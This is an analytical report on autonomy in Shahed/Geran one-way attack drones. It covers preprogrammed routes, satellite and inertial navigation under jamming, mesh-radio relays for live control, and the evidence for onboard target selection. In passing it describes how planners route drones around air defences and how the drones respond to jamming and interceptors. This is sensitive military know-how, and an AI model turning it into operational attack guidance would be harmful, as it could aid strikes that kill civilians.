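# Preprogrammed routes and onboard target selection in long-range one-way attack drones

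## What are these drones, and what does autonomy mean in a weapon?

A one-way attack drone is an uncrewed aircraft that carries a warhead and destroys itself when it hits its target. News reports often call it a "kamikaze drone" or "suicide drone". Long-range models fly hundreds or thousands of kilometres. The best known is the Iranian Shahed-136, a propeller-driven aircraft with a delta wing, which Russia builds under licence as the Geran-2. The original version flies a stored route to fixed coordinates and explodes there. Some newer ones carry cameras and radio links, and a few reportedly carry software that recognises targets. Whether such a drone is an autonomous weapon depends on which parts of an attack it carries out without human control.

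Iran's Shahed Aviation Industries designed the Shahed-136, according to Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Iran's Shahed Drones* (2026). *From Shahed to Geran*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, dates the first use of the Shahed family to 2019, when Houthi forces launched the drones against the Saudis. Pictures of the Shahed-136 and the smaller Shahed-131 surfaced only in 2021, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *The technical side of missiles*. Russia received its first shipment in August 2022, and a month later Ukrainian forces recovered wreckage marked "Geran-2" near Kupiansk. A $1.75 billion deal then brought production to Alabuga in Tatarstan, and a second plant opened in Izhevsk in 2023. The Geran-3 introduced jet engines. The Geran-4 and Geran-5 followed in 2026, and the Geran-5 drops the delta wing for an airframe that resembles a cruise missile's.

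### Cruise missiles and loitering munitions

Fabian Hoffmann argues in Missile Matters' *Missiles, Drones, and Missile-Drones?* that long-range drones and cruise missiles differ only in degree. He notes that a Shahed is a missile by NATO's definition, since it propels itself and follows a controlled course. A cruise missile usually has a faster engine, a heavier warhead and a seeker, meaning a sensor that steers the weapon during its final approach. Designers give up much of this to make drones cheap. According to Asia Times, a Shahed-136 costs between $20,000 and $50,000 and has a range of up to 2,000 km, while a Tomahawk cruise missile costs $2 million.

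One-way attack drones and cruise missiles differ less in guidance than in price. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) explains that many cruise missiles measure the ground beneath them with a radar altimeter and compare the result with an onboard map. The first Gerans combined a satellite receiver with an inertial unit, which tracks the aircraft's own movement and keeps it near its route when the satellite signal fails. They could not communicate with their operators after launch. The Block IV Tomahawk has a data link through which its operators can assign a new target in flight, but other guided weapons have no contact with their operators after launch, so a data link does not distinguish cruise missiles from drones either.

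A loitering munition is a one-way weapon that can wait over an area while an operator or its own software finds a target. Fabian Hinz's *Networking the Shahed* (Luftlage, January 2026) distinguishes loitering munitions from one-way attack drones by their equipment. A loitering munition has a camera, a link that sends video to an operator and another that carries commands back, so the operator can steer it in real time and hit moving targets. Radio control normally needs a clear line between the aircraft and a ground station, which limits most loitering munitions to several tens of kilometres without a relay. A drone that steers itself by satellite and inertial navigation doesn't have this limit, but it can hit only fixed targets whose positions its planners entered beforehand.

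### The dispute over the name

In *Loitering munitions with autonomous capabilities used in Ukraine*, a 2022 statement for the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, Connolly classed the Shahed-136 as a loitering munition and treated its use as a sign of growing autonomy in weapons. She also called it a one-way attack drone, and the only autonomous capability she specifically attributed to it was flight.

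Specialists soon questioned whether the Shahed was a loitering munition. Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, noted that its classification was under debate. They left it out of their catalogue of 24 loitering munitions and called it a "direct attack munition" because its makers did not design it to loiter. Hinz, in Luftlage, goes further and calls the loitering label a frequent mischaracterisation.

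Usage has not settled since. Drone Wars UK's *Small drones, big problem* classes loitering munitions as one of several kinds of one-way attack drone, whereas the Vertical Flight Society (2023), a technical society for aviation, treated the two terms as synonyms. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance used both terms for the Shahed-136 in a single sentence in June 2026. In *Clear Warning*, a guest commentary published by RUSI the same year, James Page still prefers "loitering munition" and objects that "one-way" is a poor description of a weapon that can manoeuvre in all directions. The objection is weak, because "one-way" means that the drone does not come back.

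Hinz and the cataloguers have the better case about the original Shahed-136. It does not wait over an area, and neither a person nor a machine looks for a target while it flies. Their case is weaker for newer Gerans with cameras and radio links, some of which Hinz calls loitering variants. The right name depends on the version, and sometimes on how the individual aircraft is equipped.

The choice of term matters because "loitering munition" has changed meaning. When Scharre and Horowitz used the term in 2015, they meant a weapon that searches an area and picks its own target with no human involved, and they could find only one in service, the Israeli Harpy. Eight years later, Bode and Watts found that manufacturers advertise most loitering munitions as weapons whose operator must approve each strike. Readers who see the Shahed called a loitering munition could therefore wrongly assume that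 the original model chose its own targets, or that an operator watched it to the end.

### Autonomy belongs to functions

The word "autonomy" has at least three meanings, which Scharre and Horowitz distinguish: how much a human takes part in or supervises a task, how complex the machine is, and which task it performs. These vary independently. A landmine and a toaster are about equally simple, and both work without human help once set, but their tasks carry very different risks. Calling a machine autonomous therefore means little without naming the task. A self-driving car, for example, finds its own way along the road, but its passenger still picks the destination.

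An attack by a drone involves four functions that matter here: navigation, finding a target, selecting it and engaging it.

Navigation takes the drone from its launch point to the place of attack. The drone usually flies through a series of stored positions, called waypoints, in order. Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017), in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, doubt that this counts as true autonomy, since a person enters the coordinates. Some drones also navigate by camera. Their software estimates the drone's position by comparing the view from the aircraft with stored images, and cruise missiles have used a similar technique for decades, according to IISS's *UAVs* (2026). A camera in a drone's wreckage therefore doesn't prove that the drone could look for targets.

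Finding means detecting objects that might be targets. Software does this by comparing sensor data with a target profile, a stored description such as the shape of a tank or the frequency of a radar. Selecting means choosing the specific object or place to attack. Engaging means making the final approach and detonating.

A preprogrammed Shahed performs only the first and last functions. People complete the two in between before launch, when they choose a point on the map. Scharre and Horowitz class such weapons as "go-onto-location-in-space", meaning that they fly to a place where someone knows or believes the target to be and don't need to detect the target. A "go-onto-target" weapon homes in on a signature such as heat, noise or a radar echo.

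Navigation is also much easier to automate than target recognition. The air holds few obstacles, so Boulanin and Verbruggen judge that waypoints and a simple means of avoiding collisions may be enough for long flights without human help. Recognition software has to pick out targets against the ground, and they found that it made many more false detections when the weather worsened or the background grew cluttered. Their survey of 381 military systems, armed and unarmed, reflects this difference. Software governed some of the system's own movement in 277 of them and supported at least part of the targeting process in 154. Only 49 could attack without the direct involvement of an operator, and most of those were defences against incoming projectiles. These counts date from 2017 and leave out guided munitions such as cruise missiles, so they don't show how many such weapons exist today.

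Navigation and target selection are separate functions, as two weapons from Israel Aerospace Industries show. The Harpy and the later Harop both fly by themselves to an area that people chose before launch, and circle there. The Harpy's software then searches for radar signals in frequency bands that its operators specified, selects a radar that matches and dives at it. If the radar switches off, the Harpy can abandon the dive and resume its search. When the Harop is used as its maker describes, an operator watches the video, picks the target and can call off the attack.

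Greater range and flight time can shift the choice of target from a person to the weapon, even if the software is no cleverer. Scharre and Horowitz compare the Harpy with the HARM, a fast American missile that also homes in on radars. The HARM has a maximum range of 90 km and stays in the air for about four and a half minutes, so it is useful only if its crew fires it at a radar they already know about. The Harpy, with a range of 500 km and a top speed of 185 km/h, can fly for at least 2.7 hours, long enough for its crew to launch it without a particular radar in mind. Its sensor may be no more sophisticated than the HARM's, but it has much more time and space in which to come across something that fits its profile. For a slow drone with a range of 2,000 km, both could be very large.

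### In, on and out of the loop

Much writing on autonomous weapons describes human control with three phrases. As Scharre and Horowitz apply them, a human is "in the loop" if a person has decided which specific target or group of targets the weapon will attack. A human is "on the loop" if the weapon selects targets itself while a person watches and can stop it. Air defences such as the American Patriot can work this way when missiles arrive too fast for anyone to approve each shot, and by 2015 at least 30 countries had defences with such a mode. A human is "out of the loop" if the weapon selects targets itself and nobody can monitor it or intervene, and the standard example is the Harpy.

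The phrases are useful shorthand, but they mislead when a writer doesn't say which function they describe. "In the loop" suggests a live connection, but this scheme doesn't require one. A missile that nobody can recall after launch still has a human in the loop, because a person chose its target beforehand. The same source also uses the terms more generally, so that a machine that does a job alone, with no possibility of intervention, has its human out of the loop. A preprogrammed Shahed fits both descriptions, because people are in the loop for the choice of target but out of it for the whole flight.

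Boulanin and Verbruggen point out that an operator's control over a weapon, including the power to cancel, may also vary during a mission. They list the Harop among weapons that have both an operator-controlled mode and a fully autonomous one. Public sources rarely show which mode a military used on a given day.

The phrases also don't measure how good the human's judgement is. A person who approves a target in two seconds because the software has drawn a box around it is as much in the loop as one who has studied the site for a week. Supervisors of air defences may be able to stop a second mistaken shot but not the first. Bode and Watts worry that control over individual targeting decisions could become "more nominal than meaningful" as loitering munitions take on more of the work. Legal and policy definitions of an autonomous weapon are meant to set the boundary more exactly, but they differ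 on where it lies.

### Five configurations

For long-range one-way attack drones it is clearer to state who or what sets the route and who or what picks the target. Five arrangements cover the cases:

1. **Fixed coordinates, planned route:** people choose both the place and the path before launch, and the drone follows them.
2. **Fixed coordinates, alterable route:** people choose the place, but the drone can change its path, for instance to avoid a threat.
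3. **In-flight retargeting:** an operator changes the target over a data link after launch.
4. **Lock-on:** an operator picks out an object, and software keeps the drone aimed at it.
5. **Onboard target selection:** people set an area or a class of targets, and the drone's own software finds the specific object to attack.

The second is more autonomous than the first in navigation, but people still choose its target. Scharre and Horowitz make the same point about any weapon that can dodge threats or reroute itself while people decide what it will hit.

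These are ways of using a drone, not models of drone. One Geran-2 may fly a planned route to a power station, while another from the same factory, fitted with a camera and a radio modem, may receive a new target from an operator on the way. A drone can also combine these methods in a single flight by following a planned route for most of the distance, changing target near the end and locking on for the final dive.

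## Who decides what when a drone flies a preprogrammed route?

People choose a preprogrammed drone's target and settle much else about the attack before launch. A hypothetical strike on an electrical substation shows what people do and what the flight computer does.

### Before and after launch

The planners first choose the substation as their target, then pick an aimpoint, the exact spot they want to hit, such as a particular transformer. A large site can have several aimpoints, and the choice affects both the damage and the danger to people nearby. The drone receives only the coordinates of the aimpoint and of the waypoints on the way there. People enter these coordinates by hand, according to the Open Source Munitions Portal's visual guide *Shahed-131 & -136 UAVs*.

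The planners also set the launch time, which together with the drone's speed largely determines when it arrives. A fuel depot may be busy at noon and almost empty at three in the morning, so in choosing the hour, planners partly choose who will be there. They can also time launches to coordinate several drones. According to OSMP, in the September 2019 attack on the Abqaiq oil facility in Saudi Arabia, nearly two dozen munitions flew in close formation and struck parts of the site in sequence.

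After launch, the flight computer repeatedly estimates the drone's position, compares it with the planned route and moves the fins to correct the course. When the drone reaches the stored coordinates, the computer puts it into a final dive, and at no point does it compare one possible target with another.

| Task | Who or what does it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the target and aimpoint | Planners | Before launch |
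| Set the route and height | Planners | Before launch |
| Set the launch time | Planners | Before launch |
| Estimate the drone's position | Flight computer | Throughout the flight |
| Correct the course | Flight computer | Throughout the flight |
| Dive at the stored coordinates | Flight computer | At the end |

The basic Shahed-136 cannot receive commands in flight, so launching it also activates it, meaning that it can then act without further human input.

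### How satellite and inertial navigation share the work

A satellite receiver calculates the drone's position from the signals of systems such as GPS or Russia's GLONASS. The error in that position stays roughly the same however long the flight lasts. But the signals are very faint when they reach the drone, so a transmitter on the ground can drown them out.

The inertial unit needs no outside signal. It measures acceleration and rotation, and the computer uses these measurements to work out how far and in which direction the drone has moved since its last known position. The motion sensor in a Shahed-136 is about as big as a cough drop, according to Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work*. But small errors accumulate. If the estimated speed is wrong by 1 km/h, the estimated position will be wrong by one kilometre after an hour and five kilometres after five hours.

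Each good satellite reading removes the error that has built up in the inertial estimate. When jamming cuts off the satellite signal, the drone can still navigate by the inertial estimate, but the error grows again from the last good reading. A drone that loses the signal 30 km from its target flies for another ten minutes at 180 km/h. In that time, the same 1 km/h error adds up to about 170 metres, enough to miss a substation and hit the street behind it. Real errors depend on the instruments and grow less evenly, but the example shows why it matters where on the route the jamming begins.

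In spoofing, the defender broadcasts false signals rather than drowning out the real ones, so the receiver calculates the wrong position. The computer may then steer the drone off a correct course. Russia has responded to both methods with antennas that cancel interference from several directions at once. According to CSIS, these antennas grew from four elements on the Iranian original to 16 on some Gerans in 2025.

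*Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026) reported that some Gerans can also navigate by camera, which makes them less dependent on satellites. One such system, Susanin, is immune to radio interference but still inaccurate, according to Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist nicknamed "Flash" who advises Ukraine's president on defence technology. He explains in the Ukrainian news report *ЗСУ роблять усе, що можуть* (24 Канал, 2026) that if satellite, radio and optical guidance all fail, the drone continues towards its set point using its inertial unit, compass and altimeter.

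### Why the drone cannot react to changes at the target

These instruments measure the drone's own position and do not detect the target. If the planners had chosen an air-defence launcher parked in a field instead of a substation, and its crew drove it away an hour after the drone's launch, the drone would still dive into the empty field. If a bus stops next to the transformer at the substation, the drone will still hit the transformer. In both cases the drone's computer has no data about the change, so it cannot react to it.

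A navigation camera doesn't solve this problem, because the software uses the picture only to work out where the drone is, even if the bus appears in it. To call off the attack, the drone would need either software that looks for people or vehicles at the target and a rule for what to do when it finds them, or a link to a person who could see the picture and intervene.

The word "precision" can mislead. OSMP describes the Shaheds as precision-guided, which for this type of weapon means that it lands close to its stored coordinates. Those coordinates may still be wrong, or the intended target may no longer be there.

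### How long is the gap between the last decision and the impact?

A drone takes 5 hours to fly 900 km at 180 km/h, and 1 hour and 48 minutes at 500 km/h.

The lower speed fits the Geran-2. OSMP gives 180 km/h for the standard Shahed-136, and *Russia's first Shaheds flew at about 185 km/h* (Mukhina, 2026) gives almost the same figure. The Geran-2 can probably fly faster for a time, up to about 240 km/h, since CSIS says the jet-powered Geran-3's top speed of about 480 km/h is twice the Geran-2's maximum.

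Ukraine's Defence Intelligence puts the Geran-4's top speed at 500 km/h, which fits the higher speed, but its range at only 450 km, according to Chomsky's *Ukraine's defence intelligence details Russia's new Geran-4 jet-powered strike drone*. NV's *Russian jet-powered drones getting faster, flying farther* (2026) reports that in August Beskrestnov estimated a range of 400 to 600 km. A target 900 km away is beyond both estimates.

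Jet drones also don't fly at top speed the whole way. A spokesperson for Skyfall, which makes interceptor drones, told Janes (2026) that jet-powered Gerans reach about 400 km/h on radar but would run out of fuel if they sustained that speed. The Geran-3 reaches its maximum speed mainly over areas with air defences and jamming, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian intelligence shows Russian jet drone components* (2025).

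The 900 km example suits the Geran-5 better. Ukrainska Pravda's *New Russian Geran-5 attack drone can fly up to 950 km* (2026) lists the drone's cruising speed as 450 to 600 km/h and its flight time as about two hours.

| Drone | Distance | Speed | Flight time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geran-2 | 900 km | 180 km/h | 5 hours |
| Geran-5 | 900 km | 500 km/h | 1 hour 48 minutes |
| Geran-2 | 450 km | 180 km/h | 2 hours 30 minutes |
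| Geran-4, at top speed throughout | 450 km | 500 km/h | 54 minutes |
| Geran-4, at a more realistic average | 450 km | 350 km/h | 1 hour 17 minutes |

The gap between launch and arrival can be much longer. Scientific American describes an attack in which more than 100 Iranian drones, including Shahed-136s, set out on a 1,700 km flight to Israel. At 180 km/h, the flight takes almost nine and a half hours.

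Flight time is also only part of the delay, because the planners' information is already hours or days old when the drone takes off. If their latest image of the substation was taken 12 hours before launch, it is 17 hours old when a Geran-2 arrives from 900 km away, or just under 14 hours old with a Geran-5. The Geran-5's jet engine cuts the flight time by almost two thirds, but it reduces the age of the information by less than a fifth. Taking a new image just before launch would reduce it more.

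How much the delay matters depends on the target. A substation will be in the same place five hours later, though the people around it may have moved. A mobile launcher may leave within minutes, so even 54 minutes can be too long. A commander can recheck the target until launch, which bears on the legal duty to verify targets. Once a basic Geran-2 has been launched, nobody can act on anything they learn afterwards.

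### How planners route drones around air defences

The shortest route uses the least fuel, but it may pass over the defenders' guns. A Geran-2 has enough range to take long detours to most targets in Ukraine, though each detour adds flight time. A Geran-4 has much less range to spare.

The choice of launch site determines much of the approach. CSIS's *Drone Saturation* counted 312 launches from Primorsko-Akhtarsk in southern Russia, 248 from the Kursk region and 160 from Chauda in occupied Crimea. Drones from Chauda can get around some of Ukraine's air defences, and because the launch sites are so widely spread, Ukraine has to disperse its own resources.

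Routes also vary in height. *Russian Drone Warfare Destruction Development Defence and Deterrence* (2025) describes how Russia began to fly its drones higher, out of reach of small arms and anti-aircraft fire from the ground, and to send cheaper Gerbera drones that resemble the Geran-2 along with them. Beskrestnov said in the 24 Канал report that by December 2026 jet-powered drones were crossing Ukraine at 5,000 to 8,000 metres and descending steeply before Kyiv to avoid radar. The upper figure exceeds the 6,000-metre ceiling Ukrainian intelligence published for the Geran-5 in January, so either the drones have improved or one of the figures is wrong.

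Planners can route a drone around defences only if they know where those defences are. The earliest Gerans did little to help planners locate them, because the drones sent back no data. A drone that failed to arrive could have gone down anywhere along hundreds of kilometres of route.

In November 2023 a Geran turned up in Ukraine with a 4G modem in a 3D-printed box taped to its tail. According to CSIS, Ukrainian analysts thought the modem reported the drone's position over Ukraine's mobile phone network. If the reports stopped before the drone reached its target, planners in Russia could infer that air defences were near the last reported position and send later drones around it.

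The theory is plausible, but poor coverage or an engine failure would also silence the modem. Planners can therefore learn little from one loss, but a good deal from ten in the same valley. The modem may also have had another purpose, compatible with the first. Ukrainian sources cited in Luftlage believe that the mobile link helps a drone estimate its position from phone masts when its satellite signal fails.

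The link's spread to later models suggests that it was useful. CSIS reports that almost all Gerans carried a standard version of it by June 2025. According to Luftlage, this version probably sends position, speed and altitude, which would help Russia track losses and improve routes. Luftlage found no evidence of sustained live control over mobile networks.

If the analysts are right, each Geran follows its stored route whatever happened to the one ahead of it, and the people who plan the next wave compare the losses and enter different waypoints. They have had frequent opportunities to do so, since three quarters of the launches in the data that CSIS analysed for *Drone Saturation* took place on consecutive days. New coordinates can be enough to explain why drones avoid the guns that stopped the previous wave, though the drones may look intelligent to an observer on the ground.

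Euromaidan Press' *Flash warns air defense crews not to wait for orders* reports that Russia now uses remotely controlled Shaheds to scout jamming and air-defence positions before a strike. Beskrestnov advised crews to camouflage themselves, change positions and avoid unnecessary firing. If crews move between waves, the planners' map of their positions will be out of date before the next drones arrive.

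### Is evasion a targeting decision?

Even if the substation drone could find its own way around a radar, it would still dive at the transformer the planners chose. A drone that swerves to avoid an interceptor and then returns to its route also attacks the target its planners chose.

The new path the software finds can still change who gets hurt, and the planners weighed only the risks of the route they chose. The new path may lead over a town that the planners had avoided, and if the defenders shoot the drone down there, the wreckage will fall on the town. A delay may also bring the drone to its target when more people are around.

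A change of course becomes a targeting decision when it also changes what the drone attacks. If the drone can't reach its assigned substation and flies to a second set of coordinates from the planners' list, people have still chosen both targets in advance. If its software instead searches for anything that resembles a substation, that is onboard target selection. Russia has also mounted air-to-air missiles on a few Gerans, and shooting back with them is a targeting decision because a person or software has to choose which aircraft to fire at.

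Most reports of Gerans taking evasive action come from Beskrestnov. In Euromaidan Press' *Russia once again finds way to evade Ukraine's smartest defenses*, he described complex manoeuvres, apparently meant to escape interceptor drones. On 30 April 2026 he wrote that Shaheds had started to manoeuvre as interceptors approached, and published a photograph of a camera that might be responsible. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia's Shahed drones go evasive, Ukraine spots possible upgrade* (2026), it was still unclear how the system worked. Militarnyi's *New Cameras and Antennas Found on Downed Shaheds* also reported rear-facing cameras and antennas for sending video, but could only presume their purpose, possibly evading interceptors or filming their tactics.

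These sightings have at least three possible explanations. One is that the drones weave in a stored pattern, whether or not anything is chasing them. Beskrestnov's observation that they react to approaching interceptors is evidence against this, but it isn't decisive. Ukrainian crews see a Shahed most closely when an interceptor is near it, so they could mistake a routine weave for a reaction.

An operator may also be watching the rear camera and steering. The video antennas fit this explanation, as does the range of Russia's remote control. NV's *Moscow upgrades its attack drones with evasive maneuver capabilities* (2026) noted that Russia could already guide Shaheds over Kyiv, Dnipro and Odesa.

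Or the drone's own software may detect the interceptor and swerve. Russia has this technology on another aircraft, the Zala Z16 reconnaissance drone. Militarnyi's *Russians Modify UAVs to Protect Against Ukrainian Interceptor Drones* reported that Ukrainians found an optical module on top of a downed Z16 that detects interceptors and triggers a programmed manoeuvre. That makes automatic evasion by a Geran plausible but does not prove it. None of these reports describes a Geran that plans a new route to its target by itself.

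Many drones escape interceptors without any such system. Flying too fast or too high to catch requires no onboard decision. The Geran-4, for example, relies on speed and altitude, according to *Russia's Jet-Powered Shahed Drones Are Quickly Evolving* (Altman, 2026).

### Drones that hit places nobody chose

Ukraine's jamming predictably sends some drones astray. CSIS noted in *Drone Saturation* that Ukraine has increasingly tried to spoil the drones' accuracy because there are too many to shoot down. According to CSIS, a Ukrainian Air Force official claimed in early 2026 that electronic warfare neutralised nearly half of the Gerans in some night attacks. But a "neutralised" drone still carries its warhead and comes down somewhere. Jamming cannot bring it down or send it to a safe place, as Beskrestnov pointed out in *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv* (Stanovych, 2026).

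A drone that drifts off course and hits a house has not selected the house, because its point of impact depends on its instruments, the jamming and the wind. It would have come down in the same spot if the house had been a car park. When software selects a target, the point of impact depends on what the drone's sensors detect, so replacing the house with a car park could change where the drone goes. Humans still bear responsibility for drones that drift, since planners who send them into a heavily jammed city know that some will stray.

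A damaged building alone is not enough to determine whether anything went wrong, or what. OSMP records a Shahed strike on a residential building in Sumy on 30 January 2025 that killed at least nine people, and another strike on apartment buildings in Kyiv in March 2025 that killed at least three. Its records don't establish whether planners chose these buildings, entered the wrong coordinates or lost control of the drones' course.

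The daytime attack on Kyiv on 2 December 2026 is better documented but still hard to interpret. According to NV's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026), 29 jet-powered drones attacked the city and its suburbs, killing nine people, injuring 47 and damaging four apartment buildings, the National Opera House and the German Embassy. Some of the damage may have come from drones defenders had already hit. In *Куда попало*, a report for the Ukrainian outlet Focus, Ханас (2026) quoted an air force spokesman confirming that debris had also fallen.

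Beskrestnov said that day that Ukraine had blocked satellite navigation and radio control over the capital, so the drones were striking "anywhere" using their autonomous guidance systems. NV took this to mean that they selected targets with onboard systems. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, also wrote that the drones used autonomous guidance, and added that some Russian designs can find and select targets without an operator. But NV's quotes from Beskrestnov mention only guidance, which could also mean inertial or optical navigation towards stored coordinates.

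His account the next day points more towards navigation. In the 24 Канал report, he said that drones crashed into buildings on the outskirts because of mistakes in how people had programmed the low approach, not because of jamming. He said a jammed drone circles over the city in search of a signal, which makes it easier to shoot down. NV had described the usual behaviour as a search for a target that continues until the fuel runs out. The discrepancy matters because only the search for a signal is navigation.

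Beskrestnov also has an interest in the answer, because he advises the government that operates the jammers. If he is right, jamming did not cause the hits on the outskirts, but his explanation does not account for the damage in the centre. Either an inaccurate navigation system or software that picked its targets badly could have scattered the drones across Kyiv. Recovered software or a stored target profile would be much stronger evidence of onboard target selection than the list of buildings the drones hit.

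## What changes when an operator can redirect the drone in flight?

A data link lets operators act on what they learn after launch, which they cannot do with a basic Geran-2. How much they can do depends on what the link carries.

### Three uses of a data link

The simplest use of a data link is to report the drone's position. The drone receives nothing back, so people still make their last decision about the target before launch. Planners can use the reports to route the next wave, but not to change the attack under way.

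An operator can also use a link to send the drone new coordinates. If an air-defence launcher has moved since planners last saw it, the operator can send its new position and the drone will fly there instead. The message is short, so even a slow link can carry it. But the operator gets no images from the drone and has to rely on other sources, such as a reconnaissance aircraft, to locate the target. Luftlage reports that Iran put a satellite phone SIM card in a Shahed used in at least one attack on merchant shipping in 2023. That connection was probably too slow for more than position reports, new tasks or updated target locations.

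Live video control demands far more of the communications link, because video has to reach the operator and commands have to reach the drone with little delay. But it lets the operator find a target that was unknown at launch, follow one that moves, or decide not to strike.

### From phone modems to airborne relays

The mobile modem that Ukrainians found taped to a Geran in November 2023 probably only reported the drone's position. CSIS describes a drone from several months later that reportedly paired a modem with a video camera. Leaked Alabuga factory documents cited by Luftlage suggest that by 2024 Russia was also exploring how to send still images over mobile data. Occasional still images are useful for reconnaissance, but an operator can't use them to steer a drone's dive.

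Beskrestnov, the Ukrainian presidential adviser, says Russia never managed to control drones this way. In December 2026 he dismissed a rumour that Russia was steering Shaheds through the Ukrainian operator Kyivstar. According to 24 Канал's *"Флеш" відповів на чутки* (2026), he said Russia had tried foreign SIM cards between 2022 and 2024, failed, and moved to its own radios. Ukrainian specialists take apart dozens of downed drones a week, and the phone companies and the security service check the network logs. He says the only phone link that still works carries position data through Russian and Belarusian masts, within 20 to 30 km of the border. An official has reason to reassure the public about the country's phone network, but Luftlage had also found no evidence of sustained control. Modems still turn up in wreckage, including that of the Geran-5 (Newdick, 2026, *Russia's New Geran-5 Long-Range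 Kamikaze Drone Could Be Air-Launched*), but their presence doesn't show that anyone was steering the drones.

Operators gained live control through mesh radios, which relay other radios' messages as well as sending their own. A command travels from a ground station near the front or the border through a chain of drones to the one that will attack, and video returns the same way. In Moroziuk (2026), *'Very difficult to defeat'*, Michael Bohnert of the research organisation RAND compares this to a bucket brigade with three or four lines side by side. If one drone drops out, the message can take another path.

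Russia seems to have tried the radios on Gerbera decoys first. By mid-2025 it had put the same radios, along with thermal cameras, on some Geran-2s.

Relays also help operators stay in contact with drones that descend to attack, when the curvature of the Earth would otherwise block the signal to and from a distant mast. Beskrestnov described one example after a drone struck his home and wounded him in April 2026. Two jet-powered Shaheds stayed at 2,200 metres and relayed the signal to two others that descended to attack, according to Levytska (2026), in *Shahed-type drones fly deeper into Ukrainian rear using relay drones*.

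### Strikes that point to live control

Footage from an attacking drone's camera is good evidence of a video link, because the camera rarely survives the impact. It doesn't prove that an operator sent commands to the drone. A hit on a moving target, unlike a hit on a stationary one, suggests that either an operator or tracking or recognition software corrected the aim after launch.

Three incidents that came to light in December 2025 feature in the case for live control, and they are not equally convincing.

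| Date | Target | Distance | Evidence of live control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2025 | Cargo ship Cenk T, in port near Odesa | About 70 km from occupied territory | Weak |
| 22 December 2025 | Goods train near Korosten | About 80 km from Belarus | Moderate |
| Unknown; footage published 25 December 2025 | Energy sites near Pryluky | About 140 km from Belarus or Russia | Good for video, weaker for steering |

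Dysa and Hunder (2025) reported for Reuters that the Cenk T was one of three Turkish-owned vessels damaged in attacks on two Ukrainian ports that day. Early accounts blamed a ballistic missile, but TWZ's *Russian Retaliation Strike Raises Stakes In Black Sea Shipping War* (2025) pointed to video that clearly shows a Shahed. Luftlage identifies the drone as a loitering Geran-2. However, the ship was in dock, according to The Maritime Executive's *Russian Drone Hits Product Tanker in Black Sea* (2025), so planners could have hit it with coordinates entered before launch.

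A less famous attack soon afterwards is better evidence. Militarnyi's *Russia Attacks UAE-Owned Ship in Black Sea With Drone* reported that the ship was moving when the drone struck, and that a crew member showed an engine that closely resembled a Geran-2's. Militarnyi inferred that the drone carried a camera.

*Train derailed in Zhytomyr Oblast, reportedly after being hit by Russian drone* (Tunik-Fryz, 2025) says the railway company reported the derailment near Korosten at 05:19 on 22 December. Luftlage dates the strike to 22–23 December. At 60 km/h, the train would have covered a kilometre every minute, so a preprogrammed drone could have hit it only by luck or if planners had predicted both arrivals almost to the second. Live control is more likely, especially as Euromaidan Press' *Russian drones build self-healing relay chains using Chinese tech* (2025) had reported in November that Russia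 was using mesh-linked drones to hunt trains. But the company's preliminary statement, quoted in Interfax-Ukraine's *Freight train derailment near Korosten likely caused by UAV strike*, said only that a detonation had hit the train, "probably by a Shahed type UAV", and that the investigation was continuing.

A Russian Telegram channel published the Pryluky footage. Drones apparently filmed it while attacking energy sites, so a video link must have worked about 140 km from the border. But the sites are fixed, so the drones could have hit them without being redirected in flight. The footage is also undated, and a Russian channel has little reason to publish video from flights on which the picture froze.

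Better evidence of live control emerged in 2026. In April Yurii Ihnat, a spokesman for Ukraine's air force, said that operators had repeatedly guided Shaheds and Gerberas in real time towards cars and mobile air-defence crews, according to Stezhensky's *Russia upgrades Shahed strikes with live guidance from inside its own territory*. On 29 September Russian forces released footage of a strike on the Inkom business centre in Kyiv. Beskrestnov, cited in Moroziuk, said that a Geran-5 hit the building while another jet-powered drone circled at almost 3,000 metres, relaying the signal and filming. This is the clearest public case of live control over a heavily jammed city, but it doesn't establish whether the operator chose the building during the flight or steered towards one that planners had chosen earlier.

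### How far does live control reach?

CSIS writes that Gerans of all series were part of the mesh network by early 2026. In January 2026, Luftlage more cautiously put the new loitering role at ranges of about 50 to 200 km and left open whether operators could control drones on deeper strikes.

Later estimates fall within or close to that range. The Kyiv analysis centre KI Insights found that a chain of relays could keep a stable connection up to 150–175 km from a ground station, about twice the 2025 distance, according to Militarnyi's *KI Insights* (2026). Beskrestnov gave a maximum of 220 km for a drone flying very high. Iranian presenters had promised the Russian military the same distance for a Shahed with a camera and a relay drone.

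More relays would extend the chain, but each one slows the connection and adds delay. Beskrestnov says Russia therefore uses no more than two or three. Texty's *Дрони стають мережею* (2026), a Ukrainian translation of a British report, says most military mesh systems become much less effective at around 100 to 200 km.

CSIS and Luftlage disagree less than they appear to. CSIS describes which models carry the radios but gives no figure for their range. Although all series take part, not every aircraft necessarily has a radio, a camera and a pilot, and a drone can relay signals for others while following its own stored route. CSIS is probably right about how widely the equipment has spread, and Luftlage is probably right about where operators could use it to steer.

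Range also depends on where the ground stations are, and relays in Belarus bring Kyiv within reach. 24 Канал's *Від Білорусі до Києва* (2026) reports that Ukraine identified four of these relays in June 2026 and demanded that Belarus switch them off. It also reports that in September Ukrainian border guards said Belarus was again helping Russia with such equipment. In October Beskrestnov said repeaters might be hidden inside Kyiv, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Hidden repeaters may enable online Shahed guidance over Kyiv* (2026). For the Inkom strike, however, he had ruled out Russian agents and attributed the link to the drone overhead.

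### How many deep strikes are still preprogrammed?

Most of Russia's long-range attack drones probably fly preprogrammed routes, but nobody seems to have published a reliable percentage. Ihnat said in April 2026 that most of the missiles and drones Russia launches have their route, speed and altitude programmed in advance. He was describing missiles and drones together, and he said this before attacks on Kyiv with jet-powered drones intensified in late summer.

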